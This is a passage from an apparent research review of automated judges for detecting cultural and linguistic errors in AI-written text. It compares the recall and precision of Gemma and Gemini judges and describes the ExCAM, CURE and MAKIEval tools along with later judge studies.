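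Recall rose more clearly, but with many more false alarms. For every 100 errors in the reference set, Gemma raised about 57 flags without guidance, of which 34 were correct. With definitions and examples, it raised about 74, of which 39 were correct. Only about a quarter of the additional flags matched a marked error, though some of the others may point to real errors that nobody had marked.

The guidance raised recall by 6.8 percentage points for thick errors and 4.5 for thin ones. The gains were statistically significant only for cultural incoherence. In the control, recall fell in four of the five thick categories, which suggests that examples help because of the errors they show, not just because they demonstrate the task. This evidence is limited because overall recall with the full examples varied by about 0.06 between runs and was only 0.04 higher than in the control.

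The benefit also varied by country. Recall rose from 0.398 to 0.479 on English responses about Bangladesh but only from 0.204 to 0.209 on those about the United States. The small American gain is disappointing because the American errors are most often thick, the kind the guidance was meant to help with.

Two Gemini models showed a similar trade-off. The table gives the average change over the three kinds of guidance that covered all seven categories.

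| Change with guidance | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | −0.009 | −0.016 |
| Precision | −0.042 | −0.039 |
| Recall, all errors | +0.049 | +0.052 |
| Recall, thick cultural errors | +0.122 | +0.104 |
| Recall, thin cultural errors | +0.096 | +0.054 |
| Recall, thick linguistic errors | +0.035 | +0.052 |
| Recall, thin linguistic errors | −0.017 | +0.016 |

The researchers ran each setting once, so the small falls in F1 may also be due to chance. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, recall rose almost as much for thin cultural errors as for thick ones, but barely changed for linguistic errors. The guidance seems to have made this judge more sensitive to culture in general. The guidance is useful when a person can review the flags and discard the bad ones, but much less useful for automatic scoring.

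### A model trained to write error reports

Other researchers have built dedicated tools instead of prompting a general model. *ExCAM* (Leiter, Song and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to report cultural errors. *CURE* (Vo and Koyejo, 2026) scored written explanations with rubrics, and *MAKIEVAL* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) linked the foods, books and other things in a text to database entries.

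| Tool | Output | Can it point to the faulty words? | What people checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExCAM | A list of errors with explanations | Yes, but with unknown accuracy | 100 texts with artificial errors |
| CURE | A score for an explanation | No | Scores for 400 explanations |
| MAKIEval | Named items and statistics about them | It finds items, not errors | The extraction of items in four languages |

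ExCAM is the most similar to the judges above. Its report gives the location, type, severity and an explanation of each error. The score subtracts 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one, so a text with two minor errors and one major error scores −7. If the report lists no errors, the score is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects the model's confidence in its report.

Training such a model requires many texts with known errors. Leiter and colleagues created them from nine existing datasets, including BLEnD, CulturalBench, CaLMQA and NormAd:

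1. They treated the answers in these datasets as free of cultural errors, because people had checked at least some of them.
2. They rewrote each item as an instruction and a response, using 50 differently worded templates.
3. They made 12,200 faulty versions using wrong answers, such as Christmas as the most important family holiday in China.
4. For datasets without wrong answers, they had Qwen3.5-122B insert errors into the text, which gave another 8,300 faulty versions.
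5. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B and Phi-3 Medium on these and 18,800 error-free versions.

On a test set with equal numbers of faulty and error-free items, the trained Gemma 3 correctly judged whether an item had an error about 80% of the time, compared with about 66% without the training. The trained model also did significantly better than the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on six of the nine datasets, although the comparison used only 100 items from each dataset and a lenient significance threshold.

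Part of this advantage comes from learning how the datasets define an error. In an item based on an international opinion survey, a response written from the perspective of a Malaysian counts as wrong if it says "Not well at all" when the most common answer in Malaysia was "Not too well". GPT-5 couldn't work out from knowledge of local life that this counts as a cultural error, but a model trained on similar items can learn the rule.

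Leiter and colleagues tested how well the training transfers by leaving out one dataset at a time and testing ExCAM on it. ExCAM did significantly better than the untrained models on four of the nine datasets. Three of these contain multiple-choice questions, and the fourth consists of short statements about cultural topics. The advantage was not significant on CaLMQA, whose long answers are the most similar to those in *JuICE*. GPT-5 outperformed ExCAM on CaLMQA even when ExCAM had been trained on it.

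The 80% can't be compared with the judges' F1 of 0.51. Responses in *JuICE* average about seven errors, so saying whether a response has any error would be easy and not very informative. ExCAM marks particular words, but Leiter and colleagues report no precision or recall for those marks.

The equal split in the test set also makes false alarms look rarer than they would be in practice. ExCAM cleared 87% of the error-free items and detected 72% of the faulty ones. If it checked 1,000 sentences with the same accuracy, and 180 of them contained an error, it would flag about 130 of the faulty sentences and 107 of the others, so 45% of its warnings would be wrong.

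Four annotators checked 100 of the texts in which Qwen had inserted errors. Three annotators read each of the 80 English texts, and at least two of them always agreed that the text contained a real cultural error. In 61% of cases, all three agreed that the marked words contained only the error. The annotators could see the original text and search online, and they did not have to come from the culture in question. Their answers show that the inserted errors are mostly real, but not that they resemble the errors native readers notice in ordinary model writing.

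The errors Qwen inserted probably don't resemble all naturally occurring ones. The prompt told Qwen to change particular details and keep the text's length and structure. This works well for inserting a false statement about a festival but is unlikely to produce an omission. ExCAM therefore had little chance to learn about missingness, where the prompted judges were also weakest. Even for the errors Qwen did insert, ExCAM reported a problem in only 67% of the texts that annotators had confirmed as faulty.

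### Rubrics for explanations

Vo and Koyejo test whether a model can explain a custom. In most of their tests, the model reads a situation, decides whether someone's behaviour is acceptable and justifies the decision in two to four sentences. GPT-5 then scores the justification from 0 to 1 on one of four qualities, each with its own dataset.

| Quality | What the explanation should do | Dataset | Range of scores |
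|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | State every essential part of the norm | NormAd | 0.40–0.55 |
| Specificity | Use the norm of the particular subgroup | SpecNorm | 0.39–0.58 |
| Connotation | Explain what a symbol means | CASA | 0.54–0.79 |
| Coherence | Connect the person, the situation and the norm | CultureBank | 0.30–0.81 |

These scores are for ten models that are now outdated, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek V3. SpecNorm is a new set of 3,766 situations about groups within countries, such as ethnic or religious minorities. Most national collections of norms leave these groups out.

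Three annotators scored 400 of the explanations using the same rubrics. Their scores correlated with GPT-5's at 0.72 to 0.81, where 1 is a perfect correlation. In the 78 cases with large disagreements, the most common problem involved fine distinctions between subgroups. GPT-5 also sometimes gave longer explanations higher coherence scores than they deserved, a bias Vo and Koyejo reduced by adjusting for length. The validation is fairly strong for average scores, but Vo and Koyejo don't say whether the annotators belonged to the cultures in the situations.

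The rubrics resemble norm-entailment tests because GPT-5 receives the norm or the symbol's meaning and checks whether the explanation contains it. They therefore miss errors unrelated to that norm or meaning, and the score doesn't show which words are wrong.

Coherence also means something different here. An explanation can connect a person, a situation and a norm well and still include a combination of foods that no local person would expect.

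Vo and Koyejo conclude from models' different strengths across the four qualities that these are independent skills. The design can't show this, since each quality appears in only one dataset. A model might do better on connotation than on specificity only because the CASA situations are easier. Scoring all four qualities on the same explanations would distinguish between the two possibilities.

### Linking text to database entries

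MAKIEval examines many short texts at once. Zhao and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, to write texts of about 50 words on everyday scenes, such as a person from China having dinner. They prompted the models in 13 languages and repeated each prompt 500 times. GPT-4o mini then picked out items such as dishes or book titles, and a program matched them to entries in Wikidata, a public database that gives each item the same identifier in every language.

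The program calculates four measures. Suppose English texts about an American reader mention *To Kill a Mockingbird* twice and *The Great Gatsby* once, while German texts mention *To Kill a Mockingbird*, *The Old Man and the Sea* and *The Hobbit*.

- Granularity is the share of items that are specific. It is 1 in both languages because the texts name books instead of genres.
- Diversity is the number of different items, which is 2 in English and 3 in German.
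- Cultural specificity is the share of items from the country in the prompt. It is 1 in English and 2/3 in German, because *The Hobbit* is British.
- Cultural consensus is the number of items that both languages share, divided by the number that appear in either. Here it is 1/4 = 0.25.

Measuring diversity across texts can reveal a fault that is hard to see in a single text. For one set of English prompts about American readers, *To Kill a Mockingbird* appeared in 499 of 500 texts.

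None of the measures shows whether an item suits its scene. Suggesting *klepon*, an Indonesian snack, at an Indonesian educational garden would raise the cultural specificity score, although annotators objected to it in that setting. A coffee shop in a Bangladeshi story might lower the score, but so might a fitting detail that originated in another country. The method also covers only concrete things, so it can't assess a greeting or a tone of voice.

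One native speaker per language checked the extraction step in English, Chinese, Arabic and Hindi, and F1 scores ranged from 91% to 95%. Depending on the topic, 26% to 36% of the extracted items had no match in Wikidata. Zhao and colleagues found many invented books, songs and dishes among the unmatched items, but a real local dish without a Wikidata entry would also go unmatched. They did not test whether texts with higher scores seem more authentic to local readers.

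### Judges tested since May 2026

Studies since May 2026 suggest that newer judges agree well with people when told what to check. In *CRISP* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol received the relevant norm and rated how well a response fitted it. Its agreement with people was 0.73 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, compared with 0.70 among people. Two judges in *The Culture Within*, a Gemma model and a Qwen model, matched annotators on about 86% of decisions about whether a response followed a documented norm. They were stricter than the annotators, so a pass from either judge was more reliable than a fail.

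Model judges also do well when a question has a short answer. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), their agreement with people was about 0.80 (kappa), the same as between two people. But two judges shared about two-thirds of their mistakes, so using one to check the other would miss most of the mistakes.

Results are much less consistent when the judge has only a general rubric. Ochieng and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Kimi-K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and two Qwen3.5 models score the African diabetes stories for cultural alignment. The models' scores correlated with readers' scores at 0.82 to 0.89 for the Luo stories and 0.67 to 0.80 for the Hausa stories. For the AmaXhosa stories, no model's scores correlated statistically significantly with readers' scores after correction for multiple tests. The models scored the Xichangana stories 35 to 45 points higher than readers did on a 100-point scale. With only 19 readers,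 the exact figures are uncertain, but a pass mark that works for Luo stories could let through many Xichangana stories that readers reject.

An overall score can seriously obscure this problem. Uzor and colleagues compared an older judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with a human annotator on 1,238 responses about Igbo culture. The model and the annotator agreed closely on language quality, with a weighted kappa of 0.83. On two other criteria, kappa was only about 0.1, and the model's average scores were roughly ten times the annotator's.

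The comparison also depends on which errors people record. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), GPT-5.4 was the most reliable judge, and its scores differed from the experts' by about ten percentage points on average. All the judges were less accurate on cultural tasks than on linguistic ones. The graders recorded 117 times as many cultural misattributions per evaluation for Iraq as for Egypt, but only 1.7 times as many hallucinations. The paper cautions that the low Egyptian rate may be an undercount, because lenient graders may not record subtle dialect mismatches. A judge that found these mismatches would then appear to raise false alarms.

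Tuning a judge on people's ratings can make it more accurate. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026) combines several models and adjusts their prompts to match human ratings. This raised accuracy on cultural appropriateness by a relative 18.9%, a gain that would take a judge from 60% accuracy to about 71%. However, tuning also makes the judge reproduce its raters' outlook. *Jury Duty* (2026) therefore compares judges with groups of people from different cultures, since a single score hides the cultural assumptions behind it.

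Unaided error finding may have improved too, but the newer studies used different tasks. In *CulSTAR* (2026), GPT-5.5 detected cultural violations in multilingual conversations with a recall of 0.85 and an F1 of 0.70. Its precision was therefore about 0.59, meaning roughly four in ten of its warnings were false alarms. The same model had a recall of 0.52 in *JuICE*, where it also had to locate the words that readers had marked.

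*JuICE* suggests giving judges access to local sources, and some systems already search for cultural information. *CulSTAR*, for example, lets a conversational agent use web search and a database of 1,268 taboos. But the agent uses these tools to write its replies, so the judge's scores don't show whether the tools would help the judge find errors.

*Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (Zamaraeva, Martínez and Gómez-Rodríguez, 2026) provides more direct evidence from translation. It tested whether models could pick out 71 famous lines from the subtitles of five Soviet comedies. Russian speakers had chosen the lines in online polls. Current models with web search found most but not all of them. The strongest translators, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, improved considerably when given a short, human-checked explanation of why each line was difficult. The models' own explanations helped less.

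Similarly, scores from a judge that assessed each line separately, using the checked explanations and reference translations, tracked people's opinions of the famous lines, while scores from a judge that rated the whole translation did not. Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest that thousands of routine lines dilute a score for the whole text. An overall score for a 400-word response could miss a short cultural error in the same way.

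Finding famous lines is probably easier than finding most cultural errors, because fans quote them constantly and collect them online.
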